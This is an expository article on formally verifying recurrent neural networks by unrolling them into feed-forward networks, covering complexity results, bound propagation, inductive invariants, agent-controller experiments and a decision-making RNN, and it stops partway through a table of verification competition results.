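# Formal verification of recurrent neural networks by unrolling: depth, known input distributions and limits of scale

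## Recurrent networks, formal verification and unrolling

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier items. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition, translation and control, and neuroscientists train small ones as models of how animals make decisions. In formal verification, a program constructs a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement on every permitted input, even when there are infinitely many, whereas testing checks only some of them.

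Most work on verifying neural networks concerns feed-forward networks, where data passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A verifier can convert a recurrent neural network (RNN) to this form by copying it once per time step, which is called unrolling. The unrolled network can be very deep, and deep networks are hard to verify. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) argues that certain RNNs are nevertheless amenable to formal analysis. These networks have few units, pass through only a few phases of operation, and receive inputs from a known probability distribution. By contrast, nobody can formally define the set of all images of cars. Judging the paper's claim first requires knowing how much harder depth makes verification.

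### The update rule and three steps of it

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, builds an RNN from two ordinary layers and a starting hidden state h₀. One layer takes the previous hidden state together with the current input and returns the new hidden state. The other layer reads an output off the hidden state. Most of the networks that matter here use the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which acts on each unit separately. The update is then

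hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state after step t, the matrices W and U hold the weights on the old state and on the input, and b is a vector of constants called the bias. Training sets W, U and b once, and the network then uses the same values at every step.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give a toy example with a single hidden unit, both weights equal to 1 and no bias, so that hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with h₀ = 0. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 the hidden state runs 0.5, 2, 1, 0. Three steps of it, unrolled, look like this:

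h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(h₁ + x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(h₂ + x₃)

Substituting each line into the next gives h₃ = ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + x₂) + x₃), which contains no loop. It is a feed-forward network with three layers that takes all three inputs together and computes exactly what the RNN computes on sequences of length three. (There is more than one way to carry x₂ and x₃ to the layers that need them, but the function is the same.)

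Unrolling works because the sequence length fixes the number of copies in advance. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, contrasts this with ordinary programs, where how many times a loop runs can depend on the data in complicated ways. He treats an RNN as an infinite family of loop-free graphs, one for each length. A verifier picks one member of the family by fixing a horizon T, the number of steps over which it checks the property. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that the standard training procedure for RNNs also relies on unrolling.

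### What a verifier answers

A verification question consists of an input set, a network N and an output condition. Jacoby and colleagues use a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q that describes *bad* outputs, and ask whether there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If no such x exists, the answer is "proved". If the verifier finds one, that x is a counterexample. Some verifiers can also return "unknown", and any verifier can run out of time.

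Suppose every input to the toy network lies between −3 and 3, and the property to verify is that the output, here just the hidden state, stays below 16 for five steps. Each step adds at most 3, so the hidden state is at most 15 after five steps and the property holds. If the threshold is lowered to 15, the property fails, with the input sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 as a counterexample. The proof covers only inputs in the specified range, so it gives no guarantee for an input of 4.

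The output condition must be stated formally. Bollig points out that if anyone could formally state when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise dogs. Verifiers therefore usually check weaker properties. The most common is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input should not change the network's classification. The input set is then a small region around a known example.

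A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property. It is complete if, in addition, it always reaches an answer given enough time. Complete methods typically translate the network and the property into constraints for a solver. Other methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once. These methods center on the reachable set, which contains every hidden state the network can be in at a given step, for all permitted inputs. The reachable set at step t consists of every state that one update can produce from a state in the reachable set at step t−1 and a permitted input.

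Exact reachable sets quickly become complicated, so many tools use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and may also contain unreachable ones. This method is sound because the property holds whenever the over-approximation contains no bad state. It is incomplete because a bad state in the over-approximation may be unreachable, so a tool that finds one has to answer "unknown" or refine the set.

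Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to numerical errors in the solvers and geometry libraries they use, though they believe the errors are insignificant.

### Depth and exact methods

A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so it is linear on either side of zero. If the side is fixed for every ReLU in the unrolled network, the whole network becomes a linear function. With linear input and output conditions, verification then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A choice of side for every ReLU is called an activation pattern, and an exact method could in principle check every pattern in turn.

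An RNN with n hidden units, unrolled over T steps, has nT ReLUs and therefore at most 2^(nT) activation patterns. The network that Zhang and colleagues verify has seven hidden units, so it has at most 128 patterns in a single step. Unrolled over 100 steps, it would have 700 ReLUs and at most 2^700 patterns, a 211-digit number.

This is an upper bound because only an unstable ReLU, whose computed input range includes both negative and positive values, forces a case split or an approximation. A verifier computes these ranges before splitting into cases, and a ReLU whose range lies wholly on one side of zero is stable and needs no split. The appendix of *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a two-step example with the same toy update. The first input lies in [0, 2] and the second in [1, 3], so the ReLU inputs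 lie in [0, 2] and [1, 5]. Neither range includes negative values, so both ReLUs are stable and plain arithmetic proves that the output is positive. If both inputs instead lie in [−3, 3], the same network has ReLU input ranges of [−3, 3] and [−3, 6], and both ReLUs are unstable.

Probably no method can avoid the exponential search in general, because the problem is NP-complete. It is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves any of those quickly on every instance. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The original proof that solutions are easy to check relied on guessing a violating input, without showing that a suitable one can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the side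 of each ReLU and then solve the linear program. The original proof that the problem is hard encoded logical formulas as networks, which requires a small component that admits only the inputs 0 and 1. The published component also admitted every value in between. The repaired one computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1.

Strictly, NP-completeness concerns the search for a counterexample. Proving that there is none is coNP-complete, the mirror image of the same difficulty.

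Two further results locate the difficulty more precisely. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, and that it is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, provided the layer can be as wide as needed. So depth is not necessary for hardness. It is sufficient, though, even for very narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network whose layers are at most four units wide and which runs repeatedly on its own output, in effect an RNN that receives no input after its starting state. They ask whether it can reach a given region within T steps:

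| Time bound | Difficulty of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| T in unary (the description is as long as the run) | NP-complete |
| T in binary (20 digits can describe a million steps) | NEXP-complete, the exponential-time counterpart of NP |
| none | undecidable: no algorithm answers every case |

The first row matches unrolling, since an unrolled network is as long as the run. The last row has a counterpart for RNNs that read a sequence. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN, whether there is a sequence of any length that it accepts. A verifier for RNNs must therefore limit the number of steps it checks, handle only a restricted class of networks, or sometimes answer "unknown".

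These results concern the worst case. Bournez and colleagues construct their hard instances by making a network simulate an arbitrary computer program, with numbers that grow fourfold each time the simulated machine moves along its tape. It's not obvious that networks trained on data resemble these instances, and Bournez and colleagues say their analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. In practice, they write, the number of unstable units determines how much computation complete solvers need. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that two such solvers, Reluplex and Marabou, could handle about a thousand units. By that estimate, 700 ReLUs should be feasible, but the number of unstable ones depends on how tight the computed ranges are, and the ranges can become much looser over a hundred layers.

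### Depth and approximate methods

The simplest way to compute ranges is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each unit and derives the bounds at each step from those at the step before. The method is sound and takes little compute, but its bounds can become loose. This is easiest to see in a case where the true answer is trivial.

Take an RNN with two units, a and b, that start out equal: a = b = x for some x between 0 and 1. There is no further input, and the update is

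a′ = ReLU(2a − 2b)

b′ = ReLU(2b − 2a)

Because a and b are equal, both differences are zero. The true hidden state is (0, 0) from the first step onward.

Interval arithmetic starts from a in [0, 1] and b in [0, 1]. Then 2a and 2b both lie in [0, 2], so 2a − 2b lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. The ReLU cuts this range to [0, 2]. The value 2 would require a = 1 and b = 0, which is impossible because a and b are equal, but separate bounds on a and b do not capture that equality. The next step repeats the error with intervals twice as wide.

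| Step | True value of a | Interval for a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x, somewhere in [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 0 | [0, 2] |
| 2 | 0 | [0, 4] |
| 3 | 0 | [0, 8] |
| 10 | 0 | [0, 1024] |

Suppose the property is that a never exceeds 3, which is true at every step. Interval arithmetic proves this for the first step but returns "unknown" from the second step on.

One remedy is to split the input set into smaller pieces and analyze each separately. With N equal pieces, the upper bound after k steps is 2^k/N. Keeping the bound at 1 after ten steps therefore takes 1,024 pieces, and each further step doubles that number. It is better here to track how each value depends on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement by Xiao and colleagues that traces each bound back through as many earlier layers as possible. In this example, tracing back one step is enough, because 2a − 2b becomes 2x − 2x,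 which is zero. Linear relaxations, which enclose each ReLU between straight lines, also preserve some relations between units, but they introduce their own errors. Lin and Hong (2026) describe in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* how these errors can pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time.

The bound blows up because the weights amplify its looseness at each step, not because of depth alone. If the 2 in the update is replaced by another positive weight w, the upper bound after k steps is w^k. With w = ½, it falls below 0.001 after ten steps, even though the method still ignores that a equals b. Two RNNs of the same size and horizon can therefore differ enormously in how hard they are to verify.

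Loose ranges also slow exact methods. In the example with w = 2, both ReLUs count as unstable at every step because their computed ranges include both signs, even though their actual input is always exactly zero. Over ten steps, that makes 20 unstable ReLUs and up to 2^20 (more than a million) activation patterns. A good solver would rule out most of these early, but doing so still takes computation.

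### The same function at every layer

An unrolled RNN differs structurally from an ordinary feed-forward network in that every layer is the same function, and Zhang and colleagues build on this difference. The fifth hidden unit at step 40 is the fifth hidden unit at step 39, one step later, so a verifier can directly check whether the set of states reachable at step 40 lies inside the set reachable at step 39. In an ordinary feed-forward network this comparison is meaningless, because each layer has its own weights and often its own number of units. The distinction depends on the shared weights. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), an article on recurrence in vision, cites a proof by Liao and Poggio that even residual networks, a standard deep feed-forward design, are equivalent to recurrent ones when certain weights are identical.

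This comparison makes it possible to prove properties of the network without unrolling it. An inductive invariant is a condition on the hidden state that meets two requirements. Every initial state satisfies it, and if a state satisfies it, so does the next state, for every permitted input. The condition therefore holds at every step, and if no bad state satisfies it, the network never reaches a bad state. Checking the second requirement involves a single copy of the network, however long the horizon.

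In the doubling example, the condition that a and b both lie between 0 and 1 holds at the start, but it is not inductive. The state a = 1, b = 0 satisfies it, but the update sends that state to a = 2, b = 0. Adding the requirement that a = b makes the condition inductive, because the update sends every state that satisfies the stronger condition to (0, 0), which also satisfies it. One check of one layer therefore proves that a ≤ 1 after any number of steps.

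The main difficulty is finding a suitable invariant. Jacoby and colleagues note that discovering one automatically is typically undecidable, so tools search only for conditions of a particular form and may find none that works. If the condition on the inputs changes halfway through a sequence, a condition on the hidden state that was inductive before the change may also fail after it.

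## An agent's recurrent controller unrolled into a feed-forward network

Unrolling requires a fixed horizon but no invariant. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) introduced unrolling as a way to verify RNNs, and they knew of no earlier method for doing so. Their RNN controls an agent, so its inputs at each step depend on the agent's earlier actions.

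### The closed loop and its properties

The environment has a state, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. At each step, the agent receives a possibly incomplete observation of that state, and its RNN computes an action from all the observations so far. A transition function then maps the current state and the action to the next state.

With this setup, the user doesn't have to specify an input set for every time step. The environment is deterministic, so the starting state determines the whole run, and a claim about a set of starting states covers exactly the input sequences those states produce. But the verifier needs a model of the environment that is linear or piecewise linear. A pendulum's motion is neither, so Akintunde and colleagues approximated it with a feed-forward ReLU network fitted to data. Their proofs therefore apply to the approximate pendulum, and to the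 real one only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The method handles two kinds of property, where C, C₁ and C₂ are conditions on the environment's state:

- **After k steps:** C holds at step k. For a cart on a track, C might be that the cart is at most 10 units from the start.
- **Within k steps:** C₂ holds at some step up to k, and C₁ holds at every step before that.

Each condition is a linear comparison or several joined by "or". The language leaves out "and" because the verifier works with the negation of a condition, and negating an "or" gives a list of linear constraints. The property must hold for every permitted starting state. An "after k steps" property concerns a single moment, so showing that a pendulum stays up throughout its first eight steps takes eight separate checks.

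### Two ways to carry the inputs

The third layer of the unrolled network uses the input x₃. In a strictly layered network, each layer receives values only from the one before it, so layers 1 and 2 have to pass x₃ forward. Akintunde and colleagues give two constructions. Input on Start multiplies every input by the input weights U in the first layer and passes the products forward. Input on Demand passes the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one by U at the layer that uses it.

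For a sequence of length three, the layers have the following weight matrices. W holds the weights on the old hidden state, I is an identity matrix that copies values, 0 is a block of zeros, and semicolons separate rows. This version of the RNN has no bias.

| Layer | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (U 0 0; 0 U 0; 0 0 U) | (U 0 0; 0 I 0; 0 0 I) |
| 2 | (W I 0; 0 0 I) | (W U 0; 0 0 I) |
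| 3 | (W I) | (W U) |

With Input on Start, layer 2 receives h₁, Ux₂ and Ux₃. Its top row computes Wh₁ + Ux₂, which becomes h₂ after the ReLU, and its bottom row copies Ux₃. With Input on Demand, layer 2 receives h₁, x₂ and x₃, and its top row computes the same sum. In both cases, a final layer computes the action from the last hidden state.

The node counts follow directly. Let i be the input size, h the hidden size and n the length. Layer l contains h hidden units and carries n − l items, each of size h in Input on Start and of size i in Input on Demand. Adding up the layers, without the inputs and the output, gives

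Input on Start: h·n(n+1)/2

Input on Demand: n·h + i·n(n−1)/2

The difference is (h − i)·n(n−1)/2, so Input on Demand is smaller whenever the hidden state is larger than the input. Input on Start would be smaller for a network with wide inputs and a small hidden state.

| Network | Input on Start | Input on Demand | Hidden units over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, i = 2, h = 3 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
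| n = 8, i = 2, h = 16 | 576 | 184 | 128 |
| n = 100, i = 2, h = 7 | 35,350 | 10,600 | 700 |

Akintunde and colleagues draw the smallest network, and their drawing agrees with the formulas. Their printed definitions don't quite match the formulas. From layer 2 on, the identity blocks are one time step too small, so the matrices don't fit together. This looks like an indexing slip. The quadratic growth comes entirely from the carried values. Jacoby and colleagues count only the copied memory units, and by their count each further step adds just h nodes.

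The treatment of negative values is a more serious gap. Akintunde and colleagues define their feed-forward networks with a ReLU on every hidden node, and a ReLU turns a negative carried value into 0. For example, with inputs 2 and −1, the toy network hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) has hidden states 2 and then 1. If the unrolled network carries the −1 through a ReLU in layer 1, the −1 becomes 0 and the second hidden state is 2. The unrolled network then computes a different function from the recurrent one, so the theorem that they are equivalent fails. The pendulum experiment also has negative inputs, since angles to the left of vertical are negative.

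Leaving the ReLU off the carrying nodes fixes the problem. This is probably the intended construction, since the paper describes the values as passing through unchanged, but neither its definitions nor its proof sketch mentions the exception. A network that must use ReLUs everywhere could carry v as the pair ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) and subtract the second from the first on arrival, which would double the number of carrying nodes. Without the ReLU, a carrying node gives the solver an equation with no cases to decide, so only 700 of the 10,600 nodes in the 100-step example involve a ReLU decision.

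### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. To express y = ReLU(z) in this form, the encoding adds a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any value that z can take in either direction. Akintunde and colleagues give the four constraints in slides for a 2019 workshop:

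y ≥ z

y ≤ z + Mδ

y ≥ 0

y ≤ M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first two constraints force y = z, and the third requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 1, the last two force y = 0, and the first requires z ≤ 0. The binary variable δ therefore indicates which side of zero the ReLU's input z is on, and a choice of values for all the binary variables is an activation pattern. The encoding assigns a binary variable to every ReLU, but only unstable ReLUs need one.

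The size of M also matters. MILP solvers typically start by solving an easy linear program in which δ can be fractional, then branch on the binaries that came out fractional. With z = 0 and δ = ½, the constraints allow y to be as high as M/2, although its true value is 0. Tighter bounds on z allow a smaller M, which reduces this slack.

To check an "after k steps" property, the verifier combines the constraints for the starting states with the constraints for the observation, network and environment at each step. It then adds the negation of C and uses the solver to search for a solution, which would be a counterexample.

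The verifier checks "within k steps" properties in a loop. At each step it keeps only the runs in which C₂ has not yet held. If none remain, the property holds. If any of them breaks C₁, the property fails. Otherwise the verifier extends the runs by one step, and the property also fails if any run remains after step k. Both procedures are sound and complete for the approximate environment. According to the slides, the problem is coNP-complete, as it is for feed-forward networks.

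This encoding is wasteful in a closed loop. The agent acts at every step, so the algorithm adds a new unrolling at each one to get the network's output, first of length 1, then 2, and so on. The unrolling for step 8 recomputes seven hidden states that the program already contains. With 16 hidden units, 128 ReLUs would be enough for eight steps, but the eight unrollings contain 16·(1 + 2 + … + 8) = 576.

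Each unrolling has quadratic size, so the program should grow with the cube of the horizon. For each unrolling method, the variable counts that Akintunde and colleagues report for up to eight steps fit a cubic exactly. Extrapolated to 100 steps, these cubics give about 11.3 million variables for Input on Start and 2.3 million for Input on Demand.

### The pendulum experiments of 2019

The test case was Pendulum-v0, a standard control task in which an agent keeps a pendulum upright with small pushes. Akintunde and colleagues trained an RNN with 16 hidden units that scores two actions, a push of −1 or +1, and takes the one with the higher score. The pendulum starts between 0 and π/64 (2.8 degrees) to the right of vertical, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3 that may carry it further right. The property to verify is that after n steps the pendulum leans no more than ε to the left. The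 tool, RNSVerify, passed the constraints to the commercial solver Gurobi on a machine with 4 GB of memory. Imperial College London publishes the tool's source code.

The table gives run times in seconds for the loosest and the tightest of the four values of ε, and the number of variables in the program.

| Steps | Start, π/10 | Demand, π/10 | Start, π/70 | Demand, π/70 | Variables, Start | Variables, Demand |
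|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.253 | 736 | 620 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.125 | 1,455 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 2.578 | 2.176 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 20.57 | 10.04 | 0.663 | 0.294 | 3,917 | 2,237 |
| 6 | 73.97 | 13.99 | 23.99 | 0.359 | 5,788 | 3,008 |
| 7 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 | 8,171 | 3,915 |
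| 8 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Input on Demand was faster at every horizon of four or more steps. Input on Start was slightly faster in five of the 32 combinations of horizon and ε, all with two or three steps, although Akintunde and colleagues write that Input on Demand performs better in all cases.

The times do not rise steadily with the number of steps. For ε = π/10, Input on Demand took 31.93 seconds at seven steps but 0.689 seconds at eight, even though the eight-step program is larger. The likely reason is that the property holds at seven steps and fails at eight. A solver can refute a false property with a single counterexample, which it may find early, but to prove a true property it must rule out every case. Luck in the search would also explain why Input on Start took a thousand times as long on the same eight-step question, though it had little more than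 twice as many variables. The fast runs at eight steps are therefore weak evidence that the method can prove a true property at that depth.

In one of the failures, for three steps and ε = π/70, the tool returned a run that starts with the pendulum exactly upright and at rest. The agent pushes it with −1 at all three steps without correcting, and the pendulum ends at an angle of −0.046, just past the limit of about −0.045. Random testing might well have found this fault too, but the tool also gives the exact run, which can guide retraining.

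The experiments stopped at eight steps, and no run took more than twelve minutes, so they did not show where the method breaks down. The paper concludes that the tool "scales well with the number of steps". The workshop slides present the same measurements but note that performance degrades as the paths get longer.

### Encoding each step once

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the repeated unrollings. Its encoding keeps the hidden state at step t−1 as a set of variables and adds one copy of the network to obtain the hidden state at step t. The program for step t+1 extends the program for step t, so program size grows linearly with the horizon. Eight steps of the pendulum network would then need only the 128 distinct ReLUs. The paper also allows non-deterministic environments, in which the transition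 function returns a set of possible next states. For example, the model can bound the effect of wind on the agent without specifying it exactly.

They also give a procedure for verifying that C holds at every step, with no time horizon. It first computes the set of all actions the agent could take on any sequence of observations from states where C holds. It then checks that each of these actions, taken from any state satisfying C, leads to a state that also satisfies C. If so, C is an inductive invariant of the environment, regardless of what the network's memory contains.

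This check is sound but can fail to prove true properties, because it pairs every state with every action. Suppose a cart moves one unit per step on a track from 0 to 10, and its controller pushes right below 5 and left otherwise. The cart never leaves the track. But the set of possible actions contains both pushes without recording the positions at which each occurs, so the check also considers a push to the right at position 10, which leads to 11, and the proof fails. The publication is an extended abstract without experiments.

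Measurements came with Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. They compared three methods on a simulated lunar lander in wind, whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units: RNSVerify, the 2023 encoding, and a new version that first propagates bounds through the steps. The new version fixes the binary of every ReLU that these bounds prove stable, and sometimes the bounds alone settle the question. The property was that the lander's tilt stays below a limit after t steps. These are the run times in seconds for a limit of π/30, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds:

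| Steps | RNSVerify (2019) | One copy per step (2023) | With bounds first (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

On this larger network, the 2019 method became infeasible at six steps. At five steps the 2023 encoding was about 110 times faster, which suggests that much of the 2019 method's running time came from encoding the same computation repeatedly, and only part of it from depth. Hosseini and colleagues report a further speedup from bounds of around an order of magnitude for longer horizons, but at ten steps it is between 3.5 and 4.1 times for the three limits they tried. The 2023 encoding's running time still rose steeply with the number of steps, from 148 seconds at seven steps to 1,392 seconds at ten.

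Smaller controllers allow longer horizons. In a pendulum task, the search checked whether the pendulum eventually swings upright and went as far as 20 steps. For a controller with 20 units, it took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds, depending on how close to upright the pendulum had to come. With two layers of 10 units, three of four runs timed out. In a task with two or four agents, each with its own RNN, Hosseini and colleagues found that verification time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

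Hosseini and colleagues also look for proofs that hold for any number of steps. One of their methods collects the reachable states step by step until a step adds no new ones. The collected set is then an inductive invariant. Jacoby and colleagues instead search for invariants that depend on the time step. For a cart that balances a pole, Hosseini and colleagues report that a controller with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever, with every check taking under 12 seconds. Their results for a single layer of 32 units are harder to interpret. The tool found an invariant for the tightest limit, which implies the three looser ones, but the published table lists no invariant for those, and two of the runs timed out.

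In 2026, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticised unrolling because the computation grows exponentially with the horizon, and closed-loop methods generally because they need an explicit model of the environment. The exponential growth comes from the worst-case search, since the constraints grow only linearly or cubically. The need for a model is a real restriction. The proposed alternative runs the trained agent, records the hidden states that occur, and trains a classifier to recognise similar states. It then samples such states and estimates what share of them leads to a bad action for a given observation. The estimate has a margin of error that holds with high probability, so the method can miss a rare history that leads to a bad action, whereas a sound verifier would not.

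## A decision-making network with known inputs and three modes

The controllers in the previous section act on an environment, so a verifier needs a model of that environment to work out which inputs can occur. The RNN that Zhang and colleagues presented at the European AI conference ECAI in 2020 does not affect its own inputs. Its inputs imitate a laboratory experiment, and the experimenter chooses their probability distribution. The network is small and follows a fixed schedule of three phases.

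### The random-dot motion task

In the random-dot motion task, a person or an animal watches dots that move in random directions on a screen but drift on average to the left or right, and has to report the direction of the drift. A weaker drift makes the trial harder. Each trial begins with the subject looking at a cross in the centre of the screen (the fixation phase). The moving dots then appear for a fixed time (the stimulus phase), and the subject answers by looking at a target on the left or right (the response phase). Neuroscientists use the task to study how decisions arise from noisy evidence.

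Instead of the screen, the RNN receives two numbers at each step. The first, x₁, is the evidence. During the stimulus phase it is drawn anew at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 0.3, and its sign gives the direction of motion. The second, x₂, switches from 0 to 1 when it is time to respond. The output is a single number for the horizontal position of the gaze.

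| Phase | Steps | Evidence x₁ | Signal x₂ | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus | 50 | Gaussian, mean μ | 0 | 0 |
| Response | 50 | 0 | 1 | +1 or −1, the sign of μ |

The size of μ is 0.001 on the hardest trials. The other sizes double from 0.016 to 1.024, and each occurs with both signs. The mean exceeds the standard deviation of the noise only at the two largest sizes, 0.512 and 1.024, so on most kinds of trial many individual samples have the wrong sign.

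The network has seven hidden units and the update

sₖ₊₁ = W ReLU(sₖ) + U xₖ + b

Here sₖ holds the values before the ReLU. Writing hₖ for ReLU(sₖ) gives the same update rule as in the first section. The output is a weighted sum of the seven entries of hₖ plus a constant. The weights and constants total 49 + 14 + 7 + 7 + 1 = 78 parameters, which the network reuses at each of the 110 steps.

Zhang and colleagues determine the network's decision from its last ten outputs, although their formula, read literally, includes eleven. The decision is +1 if all of these outputs are at least 0.5, and −1 if all are at most −0.5. Otherwise, the network has made no decision.

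Training had to discourage the network from making no decision. Experimenters reward only correct answers, so a subject who guesses on an unclear trial does better than one who never responds. Ordinary squared error instead favors not responding. If the direction is unknowable, guessing +1 or −1 gives a loss of 0 half the time and 2² = 4 the other half, an average of 2, while an output of 0 always gives a loss of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a different loss in the response phase. For outputs between −1 and 1, it is the square root of half the absolute error, so a guess gives an average loss of 0.5 and an output of 0 gives about 0.71.

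### Two properties and the theories behind them

The experiments concern two properties, each with a mirror image for the opposite direction:

- Property 1: if all 50 samples of evidence are above a threshold p > 0, the network chooses +1. If all are below a threshold p′ < 0, it chooses −1.
- Property 2: if one sample is below p′ and the other 49 are above p, the network still chooses +1. If one is above p and the other 49 are below p′, it still chooses −1.

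Property 1 needs thresholds because a trial without a decision violates it, just as a wrong choice does. Suppose the evidence is constant during each stimulus phase but increases gradually from trial to trial, from a level at which the network chooses −1 to one at which it chooses +1. The outputs change continuously with the evidence, so at some levels in between, the last output lies strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 and the rule gives no decision. If p and p′ are both close enough to zero, some of these levels violate Property 1.

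Property 2 comes from a dispute about how the brain makes decisions. Classical theories hold that a subject adds up the evidence over time and decides on the total. More recent work has questioned this, and some alternatives imply that a single strong burst of evidence can trigger a choice, even against the average direction of the evidence. A counterexample to Property 2 would be an input sequence in which one opposing sample stops the network from choosing the side that the other 49 favour.

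Such a counterexample distinguishes the two theories only if the opposing sample is limited in size. Property 2 as printed has no such limit, so even a perfect adder would violate it when one sample of −100 outweighs 49 samples of 1. The tests used ranges similar to those for Property 1, with the opposing sample at one of the first four positions.

In another version of Property 1, the network chooses +1 if the mean of the 50 samples exceeds p. (The printed formula divides the sum by 10, the length of the fixation phase, but the intended divisor must be 50, the length of the stimulus phase.) A counterexample would be a sequence whose mean exceeds p but for which the network does not choose +1, which would suggest that the network does not integrate all the evidence it receives. Zhang and colleagues did not test this version, which they call weaker than the original. It is actually a stronger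 claim, because the mean exceeds p whenever every sample does, so this version covers all the sequences in Property 1 and many more.

They define a third property, also untested, about whether the output can jump by more than 1 between consecutive steps near the end of a trial. People sometimes change their minds in this task, and the loss function does not specifically penalise such changes in the network.

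All these proofs would be about the RNN, and they apply to brains only as far as the RNN resembles one. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks resemble subjects in response time and in how accuracy varies with difficulty, and that weighted combinations of the networks' unit activations resemble recordings of neural activity.

### Why the network might be easy to verify

Zhang and colleagues list four features that matter for verification: the small number of units, the three modes of operation, the known distribution of the inputs, and the depth of the unrolled network, which is the only one of the four that makes verification harder.

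A single step has at most 128 activation patterns, which is few enough to enumerate. The network is this small partly because the researchers adapted a training method by Xiao and colleagues that produces networks that are easier to verify. They report that it made the network much smaller without hurting its performance on the task. The argument is therefore about networks trained with verification in mind, and an RNN that a neuroscientist trained for other purposes could be larger.

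Each mode simplifies the analysis in a different way. During fixation, both inputs are zero and the starting state is fixed, so running the network once gives the exact state after ten steps, which leaves 100 steps to analyse. In the stimulus phase, the permitted range of evidence is the same at all 50 steps, so the verifier repeats the same update under the same input condition. In the response phase, x₁ is fixed at 0 and x₂ at 1, so the only uncertainty is the state in which the stimulus phase ended.

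Long modes make inductive invariants possible because, for up to 50 steps, a condition has to hold through only one kind of step. An invariant of the stimulus phase may stop holding when x₂ switches to 1, so the verifier also has to show that every state satisfying the invariant leads to the right response.

The depth, however, makes verification harder, because the patterns multiply over the 100 remaining steps. Each step takes little computation because the network has few units, but 100 steps together can still be intractable. Of the features listed, only the modes offer a way around this, because an invariant covers all the remaining steps of a mode at once.

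In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues explain why each of their three techniques works on this network, and none of their reasons involves the known input distribution. Exact propagation of reachable sets is feasible because the update is a single shallow layer. Invariants are possible because there are few modes and each lasts a long time. Refining approximations is effective because rough approximations often suffice. They list the known distribution as an advantage because it makes the input signal "well defined", which matters for stating a property rather than proving it.

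### The comparison with image classifiers

A verifier cannot prove that a classifier recognises every car without a formal definition of all car images. It checks robustness instead, usually by letting each pixel of a labelled image change slightly.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows how far this has come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task, which consists of a classifier, one input image, a limit on how much the image may change, and a timeout. The table shows results for three image benchmarks from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A task counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

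| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |
| ResNet (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 |
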